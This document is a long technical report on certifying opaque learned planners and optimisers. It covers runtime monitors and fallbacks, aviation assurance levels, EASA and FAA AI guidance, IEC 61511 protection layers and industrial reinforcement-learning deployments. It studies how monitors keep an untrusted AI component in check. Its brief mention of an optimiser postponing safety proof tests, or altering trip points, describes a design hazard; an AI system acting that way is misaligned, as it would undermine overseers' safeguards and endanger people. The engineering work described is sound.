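Frequent switching between controllers, which engineers call chattering, can itself be dangerous. Suppose the reactor's monitor switches to a fallback with full cooling when the pressure reaches 11 bar, and returns control to the optimiser as soon as the pressure falls below 11. The optimiser still ranks the cheaper schedule higher, so it cuts the cooling again and the pressure rises back to 11 bar. The valves may then open and close every few minutes, wearing out the equipment that the fallback needs.

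Engineers can prevent repeated switching between the planner and the fallback by using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. If the fallback keeps control until the pressure is below 10 bar, small fluctuations around 11 bar no longer cause it. A minimum time in fallback has a similar effect. Engineers can also let the fallback keep control permanently after a certain number of takeovers. ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the planner wasn't working properly.

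When a system has several monitors, they can also issue conflicting commands, such as a climb to avoid a hill and a descent to avoid an aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the designer has to set priorities in advance so that the switch always receives a single instruction.

The switch to the fallback needs its own tests. The planner may have put the aircraft into a steep bank that the fallback's designers never considered, or the fallback may start with an outdated speed estimate. Wan and colleagues' bound covers these cases only if *η* holds for every possible planner, including one that triggers the fallback as often as possible. Engineers who have tested their fallback only from calm, level flight don't yet have such an *η*. They need to test it from the edge of the safe set, at the highest permitted speed and several times in a row.

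## Certifying an opaque planner in aviation

After a monitor and its fallback pass their tests, an aircraft maker still has to convince an aviation authority that the design is safe. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Neither has finished writing rules for planners that learn, so applicants start from the rules for conventional systems.

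### From a hazard to an assurance level

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) summarises the safety assessment procedure in ARP4761A, a guideline from the standards body SAE International. Engineers first ask how each of the aircraft's functions could fail. They list the failure conditions, meaning harmful effects on the aircraft, and classify them by severity. They then assess the proposed design, derive safety requirements and give each part a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously its developers must work.

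For large aeroplanes, the conventional targets and levels are as follows.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
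| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |

Parts whose failure has no effect on safety get level E. The regulation requires only that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. Official guidance derives the figure of one in a billion from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions allows each to occur at most once per billion hours. The hundred is an assumed round number, and FAA guidance has accepted one per million hours for the simplest piston-engined aeroplanes.

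### Why software has no failure rate

A failure condition such as the aircraft diving without a command must occur less than once in a billion hours. People often mistakenly apply this target to the flight software itself. Engineers show that a design meets the target by combining the failure rates of its hardware. For example, if two flight computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

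This multiplication doesn't work for software. If both computers run the same program, one error can disable both at once. A program also doesn't wear out, but makes the same error whenever the same conditions arise. No feasible test is long enough to show that those conditions arise less than once in a billion hours. Authorities therefore judge software by how rigorously its developers specified, reviewed and tested it. A level A program has gone through the strictest process, but nobody has measured its failure rate as one in a billion hours.

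The standard for this process is DO-178C. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record doesn't count software that correctly carries out a bad requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The program did what its requirements specified. Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, so the error came before anyone wrote the code. The maker of an opaque planner could make the same kind of error in its requirements, however carefully it verifies the planner.

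### What DO-178C requires

Under DO-178C, developers break the system's requirements into software requirements, then into detailed ones that a programmer can implement directly. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers check every stage, and testers write tests from the requirements. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers examine how the software behaves after equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which someone other than the developer must check, and Level D has 26.

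The developers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program diverts an aircraft if the alternate airport is open and either fuel is low or the destination is closed. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test that triggers a diversion may be enough. At level B, they must also produce both results, divert and don't divert. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests do this:

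| Alternate open | Fuel low | Destination closed | Divert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Closing the alternate changes the result from the top row to the second. Coverage matters because the tests come from the requirements. If no test reaches a line of code, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

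### Where an opaque planner falls short

Passing the coverage test doesn't show that a neural network behaves correctly. The network's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds, and every input runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know certification from the applicant's side.

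Traceability is a harder problem. An engineer can write the requirement that ACAS Xu must turn away from an aircraft straight ahead, but can't point to the weights in the network that implement it, or tell whether any weights implement behaviour that nobody asked for. Much of what the network has to do appears only in the training data, not in written requirements.

A hand-coded search-based planner is easier to certify because its developers can trace each line of code to a requirement, such as "discard any route that passes within 300 metres of the ground". But a few tests may run every line of a search that can return millions of different routes, so full code coverage provides little evidence that the routes are safe. Developers also have to show how long the program can take in the worst case, which is impossible if the search has no limit. JPL's engineers solved this for Perseverance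 by restricting the search. A genetic algorithm makes random choices, so it needs a fixed random seed for developers to repeat a test exactly.

The code that looks up an entry in ACAS Xu's original tables is easy to verify, but the 449 million entries are not. Although DO-178C covers data of this kind, no reviewer can read every entry, so engineers need something like the regions that Jeannin and colleagues proved safe.

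Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a 2021 industry review from SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, found the traditional methods insufficient by themselves for machine learning. The authorities agree, but they differ on what to add.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the training. Applicants have to show that they found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it has never seen. In the usual V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the process W-shaped.

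For a route planner, the applicant would first define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the planner will operate, such as the range of winds, altitudes and aircraft weights. The training data must represent these conditions and contain few errors, and the applicant must test the planner on separate data. The applicant must also quantify how much worse the planner could perform in service than in the tests, and show that small changes in the input don't disrupt its planning. If engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's smaller computer, they must show that the conversion didn't make it perform worse. Christensen and colleagues note that statistical testing alone can't satisfy these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space.

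These objectives come from a concept paper; EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper isn't law, and following it doesn't guarantee approval, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant and the agency will settle an unusual question. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and only if they contain nothing at level A or B. That excludes planners trained by trial and error, as well as any learned planner whose errors alone could destroy an aircraft.

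EASA also classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, and describes four levels in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | A program compiles wind data in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | A planner suggests three routes to a dispatcher |
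| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | A planner changes the route while a pilot can override it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | A planner flies a cargo aircraft with nobody watching |

This scale is separate from the assurance levels. A Level 1 planner could still need a high assurance level if pilots had no time to check its advice.

In the same paper, EASA concedes that an AI tool may not need qualification, the formal approval of a tool, if an approved organisation uses it and independently verifies all of its output. For example, if an airline has a language model draft its routes on the ground and a separate program checks every route in full before departure, the airline might have to qualify only the checker. Having a dispatcher glance at each route and click "accept" would presumably not count as full verification. DO-178C follows the same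 principle for the tools that software developers use.

### From the 2025 proposal to Issue 03

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and is the first step towards turning the concept papers into regulatory material. It applies to Levels 1 and 2, and to supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reproduces EASA's plan to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI later. EASA also planned a second proposal to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026.

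The concept papers have meanwhile gone further than the proposal. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 operations, in which the human may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). It is therefore the first EASA guidance to cover most of the planners that concern a verifier, but it is still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

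The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the opening chapters. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a system that learns or reasons, and asks applicants to bound the uncertainty instead. Applicants use the operational design domain as a substitute for traceability. They can't show which requirement produced a particular turn, but they can show that the planner was operating in conditions covered by their evidence. This is a weaker claim, since ACAS Xu's early networks failed in encounters well within their intended conditions.

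EASA uses "symbolic AI" to mean software that draws its own conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge. That could include a planner that searches over a written model of the aircraft, but a program that only follows hand-written rules is still conventional software. The applicant should agree with EASA early on which category the planner belongs to, because the category determines the evidence required. Large language models are also in scope, but only under strict limits on criticality.

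For Level 3, EASA proposes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system supervises. Delegated oversight clearly resembles runtime monitoring, although a monitor that only checks distance to terrain does much less than an attentive pilot.

Issue 03 would also let an AI system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower. A planner that routes aircraft around storms better than dispatchers do might benefit. The reduction isn't available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it can't lower a learned planner from level A where a mistake would destroy the aircraft. Applicants may also gather evidence from "shadow operations". A route planner could run on ordinary flights for a year without controlling anything, while engineers compare its routes with those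 the crews flew. This would provide realistic inputs at low risk, but it couldn't show the results of the planner's own choices, because the aircraft would follow the crew's route.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024), released that August, sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in service, from "learning" AI, which does. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned to issue a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a path to certification early.

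For each new project, the FAA and the applicant use an Issue Paper to agree on the evidence. In the best example, which is close to planning, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a computationally intensive algorithm in a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because the pilot always decides, which put the software at level D. It documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an Issue Paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the requirements for the network were not relaxed even though it was only one component of a larger program.

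An approved Issue Paper is an agreement about evidence, not a certification of the product. In Europe, CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a forecast by EASA's AI programme manager that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. Anyone citing that system as a precedent should check that the certificate was issued, and should note that detecting traffic is a different task from choosing a route. Conventional software can already do some planning by itself, as Garmin's Autoland does in aircraft certified by the FAA.

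SAE and EUROCAE are trying to write a standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, that both authorities could accept, as they accept DO-178C. The first issue will cover only models that learned offline from labelled examples, up to level C, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Developers can't use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. The committee had about 1,800 comments to resolve from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and a report on what reinforcement learning would need as due in June 2027.

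Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has doubts about the draft, because it says more about how to develop a model than about how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much a small change in input alters its output, and to show that the installed system meets them. This seems the better emphasis for an opaque planner, because a careful process could still have produced the ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran tested, while a sensitivity test might have caught their sudden change of advice.

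Using a neural network brings failure rates back into the discussion of software. A developer may know that a network gives a wrong answer for one test input in 10,000, a figure that nobody has for conventional code. The safety assessment then has to treat such errors as expected events, and the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate them.

### Evidence about the policy or about the monitor

An applicant whose planner was trained by reinforcement learning has two main options. The first is to try to certify the policy directly. EASA's early guidance did not cover such policies, so researchers have begun to propose guidelines for certifying them in air transport operations. The second option is to argue that a runtime monitor keeps the aircraft safe whatever the policy does.

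Learning assurance is harder to apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, so engineers can inspect the examples and count the errors. Reinforcement learning has no such answers, only a reward and usually a simulator. To certify a policy directly, the applicant would need evidence that the reward reflects the intended function, including the constraints, and that the simulator resembles the real aircraft. The resemblance matters most in the situations the finished policy leads to, which may differ from those early in training. The policy's decisions also affect its later inputs, so measuring the accuracy of single decisions can't replace testing whole flights.

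An applicant who relies on a monitor has to show little of this. They have to show that the monitor recognises every relevant danger in time, that the fallback works from every state in which it may take over, and that the planner can't bypass either. In the US military, this argument would have to meet the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, the Defense Department's airworthiness certification handbook. Each programme selects and adapts the criteria for its aircraft, which makes it easier to accommodate an unusual design. The argument would still have to cover the aircraft's software, its flight controls and how they work together. Even if the military accepted it, the FAA and EASA wouldn't have to accept the same argument for a civil aircraft.

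### A route planner for an uncrewed cargo aircraft

Suppose a company wants to fly an uncrewed cargo aircraft of several tonnes over hills and towns. A neural network chooses the next waypoint every minute. The company classifies flying into high ground above a town as a catastrophic failure condition. Assume the authority applies the same targets and levels as for an airliner.

If the company allocates this hazard to the planner alone, the planner needs level A. The company would have to trace the rule "stay 300 metres above the ground" into the network's weights, which nobody knows how to do. The new guidance does not provide another route to level A. EASA's initial policy excludes level A, the joint standard stops at level C, and the FAA's agreement with Collins was for level D. A hand-written search might qualify in principle, but the company would have to develop all of the search's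 code to level A.

The company could instead add a monitor that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map, and a fallback that climbs and flies to a reserved landing site. SAE's guideline for aircraft systems, ARP4754B, allows two independent functions to have different levels when a catastrophe requires errors in both. One must be at level A, but the other can be as low as C if its errors alone can't cause anything worse than level C allows for. The monitor and the fallback would be at level A, and the planner could be at C.

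| Evidence | Hazard allocated to the planner | Hazard allocated to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's assurance level | A | C at the lowest |
| Requirements on the planner | Every rule about terrain, traced into the code or weights | Useful routes and a limit on how often it triggers the fallback |
| Monitor and fallback | None | Level A, with tests from every state in which they may take over |
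| Terrain map | Accurate in the planner | Accurate in the monitor, preferably from another source |
| After retraining | Repeat the level A case | Repeat the level C case and check that nothing has changed for the monitor |

At level C, the joint standard would cover the planner, provided it learned from labelled examples. The first issue of the standard wouldn't apply if the network learned by trial and error, so the company might have a slow conventional solver plan many routes and train the network to imitate them.

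The company still has to meet the probability target for hardware. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours, and technicians test it every ten flight hours. A silent failure then lasts five hours on average, so the chance that the monitor is not working at any moment is about 5 in 100,000. If the planner sends a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the aircraft will hit the ground about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times more often than the target of once in a billion hours. With two independent monitors, it would happen about once in 300 billion hours.

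However, the authority may not let the company use the figure of one dangerous command in 1,000 hours, because it is a failure rate for software. The engineers then have to assume that the planner's commands would always fly the aircraft into the ground. With one monitor, the aircraft would crash as soon as the monitor failed, which happens once in 100,000 hours. With two, both would have to fail between the same two tests. The chance of this is 1 in 100 million per ten-hour period, or one in a billion per hour, which only just meets the target. These calculations don't cover errors in software that both monitors share, so that software has to be at level A.

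Smaller drones may avoid most of this process. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA, a method for medium-risk drone flights in the EU's "specific" category, under which operators provide evidence in proportion to the risk of the operation. A company that moves its route from a town to the open sea puts fewer people at risk, so it can expect to need less evidence for the same planner.

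### Whether the monitor settles the matter

The case for the monitor is strong when the hazard is terrain, as with Auto GCAS, because a program that calculates whether an aircraft can still climb over a hill is small enough to go through a level A process.

EASA may be harder to convince. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it does not lower the assurance level of a learned component simply because the component is part of a larger system. An independent monitor outside the component could probably still justify a lower level, but the company should get EASA's agreement before designing the aircraft on that assumption.

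The planner's quality still affects safety. Suppose it triggers the fallback once in 100 flight hours, and each unplanned landing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The fallback would then cause a fatal accident once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet the target, the company would have to show that the planner triggers the fallback no more than once in 100,000 hours, which would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a takeover. If a safer landing procedure reduced the chance of a death to 1 in a million per landing, one takeover in 1,000 hours would meet the target.

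The terrain monitor also protects only against terrain. The same planner could fly the aircraft into a thunderstorm or use so much fuel that the aircraft could not reach the reserved landing site. A fuel monitor is fairly simple because it only has to compare the remaining fuel with the fuel needed to reach that site. Protecting against storms is much harder because they move, the forecast may be wrong, and the fallback's own route may lead through one. The company therefore has to check whether a level A monitor could recognise each failure condition on its list in time. If not, it has to forbid the conditions in which the hazard can arise, have an independent checker approve the complete route before departure, or leave that decision to a pilot on the ground.

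## Protecting a process plant from its optimiser

The cargo aircraft company needed a new monitor and an authority willing to accept it, but chemical plants and refineries have used a similar arrangement for decades. A separate safety system shuts the plant down when the ordinary controls fail, and engineers rely very little on the ordinary controls for safety. They can therefore add an opaque optimiser to those controls without having to explain its choices, as long as the safety system is independent of the optimiser and reliable enough.

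### From production targets to emergency shutdown

A large plant usually has three layers of ordinary control and a separate shutdown system. The reactor's numbers are again invented.

| Layer | Job | How often it acts | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time optimisation | Calculates the most profitable targets for the plant | Every few hours | Make 40 tonnes this shift, at 10.4 bar |
| Model predictive control | Uses a model of the plant to plan moves towards those targets | About every minute | Raise the feed in small steps as the cooling catches up |
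| Basic process control | Moves valves to keep each measurement at its set value | Every second or faster | Open the cooling valve from 50% to 53% |
| Safety instrumented system | Shuts the process down if a measurement reaches a trip point | Only in an emergency | At 11 bar, cut off the feed and turn on full cooling |

Most of a plant's basic controllers are PID controllers, which adjust a valve according to how far a measurement is from its set value, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control, of which model predictive control is the best-known kind, gives the PID controllers their set values. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, explains that advanced control reduces fluctuations, so a plant can run closer to its limits. If a reactor's pressure swings 0.5 bar either side of its target under manual control and an alarm sounds at 10.5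 bar, operators have to aim for 10 bar. If a better controller reduces the swings to 0.1 bar, they can aim for 10.4 bar.

An opaque planner can work in any of the three ordinary layers. The reactor's optimiser does the work of the top two and sends its commands directly to the valves.

The safety instrumented system works the same way whatever the optimiser's objective is. It has its own pressure sensor, its own computer and its own shut-off valve in the feed line. If the pressure rises above 11 bar, the computer cuts the power that holds the valve open, and a spring closes it. A power failure also closes the valve. As a result, many faults shut the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected.

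### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards for these systems. IEC 61508 applies to electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511, *Functional safety* (2003), covers the specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance of a safety instrumented system. A second edition replaced it in 2016.

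Engineers give each safety function, such as the shutdown at 11 bar, a safety integrity level (SIL). If a function is needed no more than once a year, its SIL limits the probability that it fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
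| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* lists the same bands but wrongly labels them as probabilities per hour. A function with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each hour would fail about nine times a year. IEC 61508 does use hourly failure rates for functions that act more than once a year, but they are much lower. SIL 2 requires a rate below one in a million per hour.

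A shut-off valve can stay open for years, and nobody may notice that it has stuck. Technicians therefore carry out proof tests, in which they check that the whole function works, from the sensor to the valve. If a function fails silently *λ* times a year and technicians test it every *T* years, its average probability of failure on demand is about

PFD = λT/2

For example, a function that fails once in 50 years has *λ* = 0.02. Testing it every year gives a PFD of 0.01, and testing it every three years gives 0.03. Some proof tests interrupt production, so an optimiser that also schedules maintenance would save money by postponing them. Engineers should keep the test dates out of its action set.

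To achieve a safety integrity level (SIL), a function must have a low calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) and a minimum amount of redundant hardware. Its developers must also follow a controlled process, as in aviation.

### Why the optimiser gets no safety credit

IEC 61511 limits how much engineers can rely on a plant's ordinary control system for safety. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, clause 9.3 lets them claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for this system, which the standard calls the basic process control system. It can also appear at most twice in the analysis of one accident, for example once as the cause and once as the alarm that warns the operator. Kenexis adds that a second controller on hot standby, ready to take over from the first, does not count as redundancy.

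IEC 61511 also bars engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless the system itself meets the standard. A supplier who claims that an optimiser would cause a dangerous situation only once in a thousand years can't use that figure in the safety analysis, however good the test results are.

Claiming more safety credit for the optimiser would mean treating it as safety equipment. The *IEC61508 Guide* explains that a control system that carries out safety functions is itself a safety-related system. The optimiser's developers would then face the same problems that opaque planners pose in aviation. It is usually much cheaper to give the optimiser no credit and assume that it can send the worst command in its action set at any time.

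The plant's other protection layers must be able to handle any command the optimiser can send. Engineers may have sized the relief valve, which lets gas out when the pressure gets too high, for the way operators used to run the plant. If the optimiser can combine a wide-open feed valve with weak cooling, the relief valve must be large enough for that combination, even if no operator ever tried it. The optimiser must also be unable to change trip points or alarm settings, or to switch off a safety function for maintenance.

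### A layer-of-protection calculation

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to check whether a plant has enough protection. For a given accident, they estimate how often a situation arises that could lead to it, then multiply that frequency by each independent layer's probability of failure. Each such situation is called a "demand" on the layers.

In this illustrative example, the accident is that the reactor bursts. There are 0.1 demands a year. An operator who hears the alarm fails to stop the pressure rise 1 time in 10, the shutdown function fails 1 time in 100, and so does the relief valve. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE, uses 1 in 100 for a relief valve in first estimates, but gives a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 because so much depends on service conditions. The frequency of the accident is

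0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

This is one event per million years. The company's target is one per 100,000 years, which is close to aviation's one in a billion per hour. The plant's event rate is therefore a tenth of the target rate, but only until the optimiser is installed.

| Situation | Demands per year | Alarm response fails | Shutdown fails | Relief valve fails | Expected frequency | Compared with the target |
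|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the optimiser | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in a million years | Ten times better |
| Optimiser runs closer to the limits | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in 100,000 years | Just meets it |
| Alarm also shares the optimiser's faulty sensor | 1 | No credit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Misses it tenfold |
| Shutdown function shares that sensor too | 1 | No credit | No credit | 1 in 100 | Once in 100 years | Misses it a thousandfold |

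The optimiser can use up the margin while working correctly. When the reactor ran at 10 bar, a disturbance had to add 1 bar to reach the trip point. At 10.4 bar, 0.6 bar is enough, and small disturbances are more common than large ones.

The third row assumes the shared sensor reads 0.8 bar too low. The optimiser holds the reading at 10.4 bar, so the real pressure climbs towards 11.2. The alarm would sound at a real pressure of 11.3 bar, but the shutdown function has its own sensor and trips at 11, so the operator gets no warning. The row is somewhat pessimistic, because it gives the alarm no credit for any demand, even those the sensor did not cause. If the sensor caused only half of the demands, the expected frequency would be 5.5 per 100,000 years, which still misses the target.

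The company could give the alarm its own sensor, which would return the plant to the second row. It could also improve the shutdown function to 1 failure in 1,000, or prevent the optimiser from setting pressure targets above 10 bar. The sensor is probably a better choice than the lower pressure limit, which costs money on every shift, but adding the sensor leaves no margin for errors in the other estimates.

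The calculation can also set a requirement for the optimiser. With the alarm on its own sensor, the layers reduce the frequency of accidents by a factor of 100,000, so the target allows at most one demand a year. Engineers can measure the demand rate without understanding the optimiser's search. By the rule of three, three years without a demand would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one a year. Engineers can get an earlier warning by counting how often the pressure passes 10.5 bar.

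If the optimiser caused a demand every month, the multiplication would no longer be valid, because the plant would need the shutdown function more often than technicians test it. The engineers would have to use hourly failure rates instead.

The credit for the alarm also depends on whether the operator has time to act. If the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a minute, she has ten minutes between the alarm and the trip, but at 0.4 bar a minute she has only 75 seconds, which is too little time to find the cause. An optimiser that runs the reaction faster can therefore remove the alarm's credit without changing the alarm.

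She also has to notice the alarm among all the others. Romania's largest refinery had over 2 million alarms a month before a clean-up, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*. That is about 46 a minute. An industry guideline recommends no more than one every ten minutes per operator in steady operation. Emerson, the software supplier, says the clean-up cut the total to below 50,000 a month, which meets the guideline only if about a dozen operators share the alarms.

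### Learned control in working plants

The longest-running public example is a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR when the trial began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control couldn't handle this well, so ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa trained a policy by reinforcement learning.

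Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the companies introduced the policy. They trained it on a simulator, then engineers reviewed its behaviour and went back to training if they found it hard to explain. For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted by hand. After that, it controlled the two valves directly, within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off at any time.

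The policy first ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption after nearly a year of testing and reported that the policy had used 40% less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been running for over four years without problems related to the model.

Yokogawa also reports that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. This is encouraging, but the next modification may affect the model's performance more.

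Other companies have since given learned controllers more valves or larger units. The oil company ENEOS (2024) reports that an AI system has run a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. An earlier system from the same developers has run a butadiene unit there since January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023). At Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's learned controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The German company Evonik has been more cautious. Its models recommend operating conditions and people decide whether to use them, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*.

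| Plant | In use since | Authority | Published safeguards | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | January 2022 | Two valves | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks, operator stop | 40% less steam than manual control |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki crude unit | January 2024 | 13 valves, using up to 930 sensors | None in the 2024 announcement | More stable and efficient than manual control |
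| Aramco, Fadhili | 2025 | Core of the acid gas removal unit | Training on a simulator, existing plant safety functions | 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) |
| Evonik, 1-butene distillation | Late 2024 | Recommendations only | Operator review | 6% less steam |

The crude unit may have safeguards that ENEOS's announcement doesn't mention, since a refinery needs a shutdown system whoever controls its valves. But an engineer can't cite the announcement as evidence that the unit's protection layers are independent.

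Nearly all the results come from companies that sell or use the systems. The 40% saving applies to one column, and it is large partly because the system was compared with people adjusting valves by hand. Aramco was still evaluating its system when it gave its figures. Evonik's researchers published their result in a journal, so it is easier to examine, but they compared steam use before and after the change, and other things may have changed too. Switching between controllers every day, as Luo and colleagues did in two buildings, would give stronger evidence.

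Claims to be first depend on definitions. Yokogawa called its 35-day run a world first, but Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) had already announced a two-day autonomous run at Kawasaki. For a verifier, the duration and safeguards of a run matter more than whether it was first.

The published accounts of the Yokkaichi column don't give the frequency with which the safety functions had to act, which is the number a safety engineer most needs. If "without problems" meant they never had to act in the four years, the demand rate would be at most 0.75 a year with 95% confidence. That would be low enough for the reactor in the second row of the LOPA table, but not for the one in the third.

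Independent researchers have found few deployments to study elsewhere. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that reinforcement learning on real equipment is relatively rare in power systems and mostly confined to low-risk uses, such as managing energy use in buildings. Google's data centre cooling is also a low-risk use.

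Suppliers have also begun to automate the operator's part. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a trial at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents deal with abnormal situations for the operator. Honeywell says this will let less experienced operators run plants. If so, the LOPA needs revising, because its 1 in 10 failure probability for alarm response is based on a trained person who doesn't depend on the system that caused the problem. If an agent handles the easy disturbances, operators face only the hard ones and get less practice. An agent that uses the same data as the optimiser may also make the same mistake.

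### AI inside the safety system

Putting AI into the safety function is much harder to justify. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. The reactor's optimiser belongs to the second group. An AI that decided when to trip the reactor would belong to the first, and someone would have to show that it meets the required SIL.

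TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC plans for it to cover the same three uses, with material on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a supplier who claims that an AI safety function complies should have to name the standard and the clauses.

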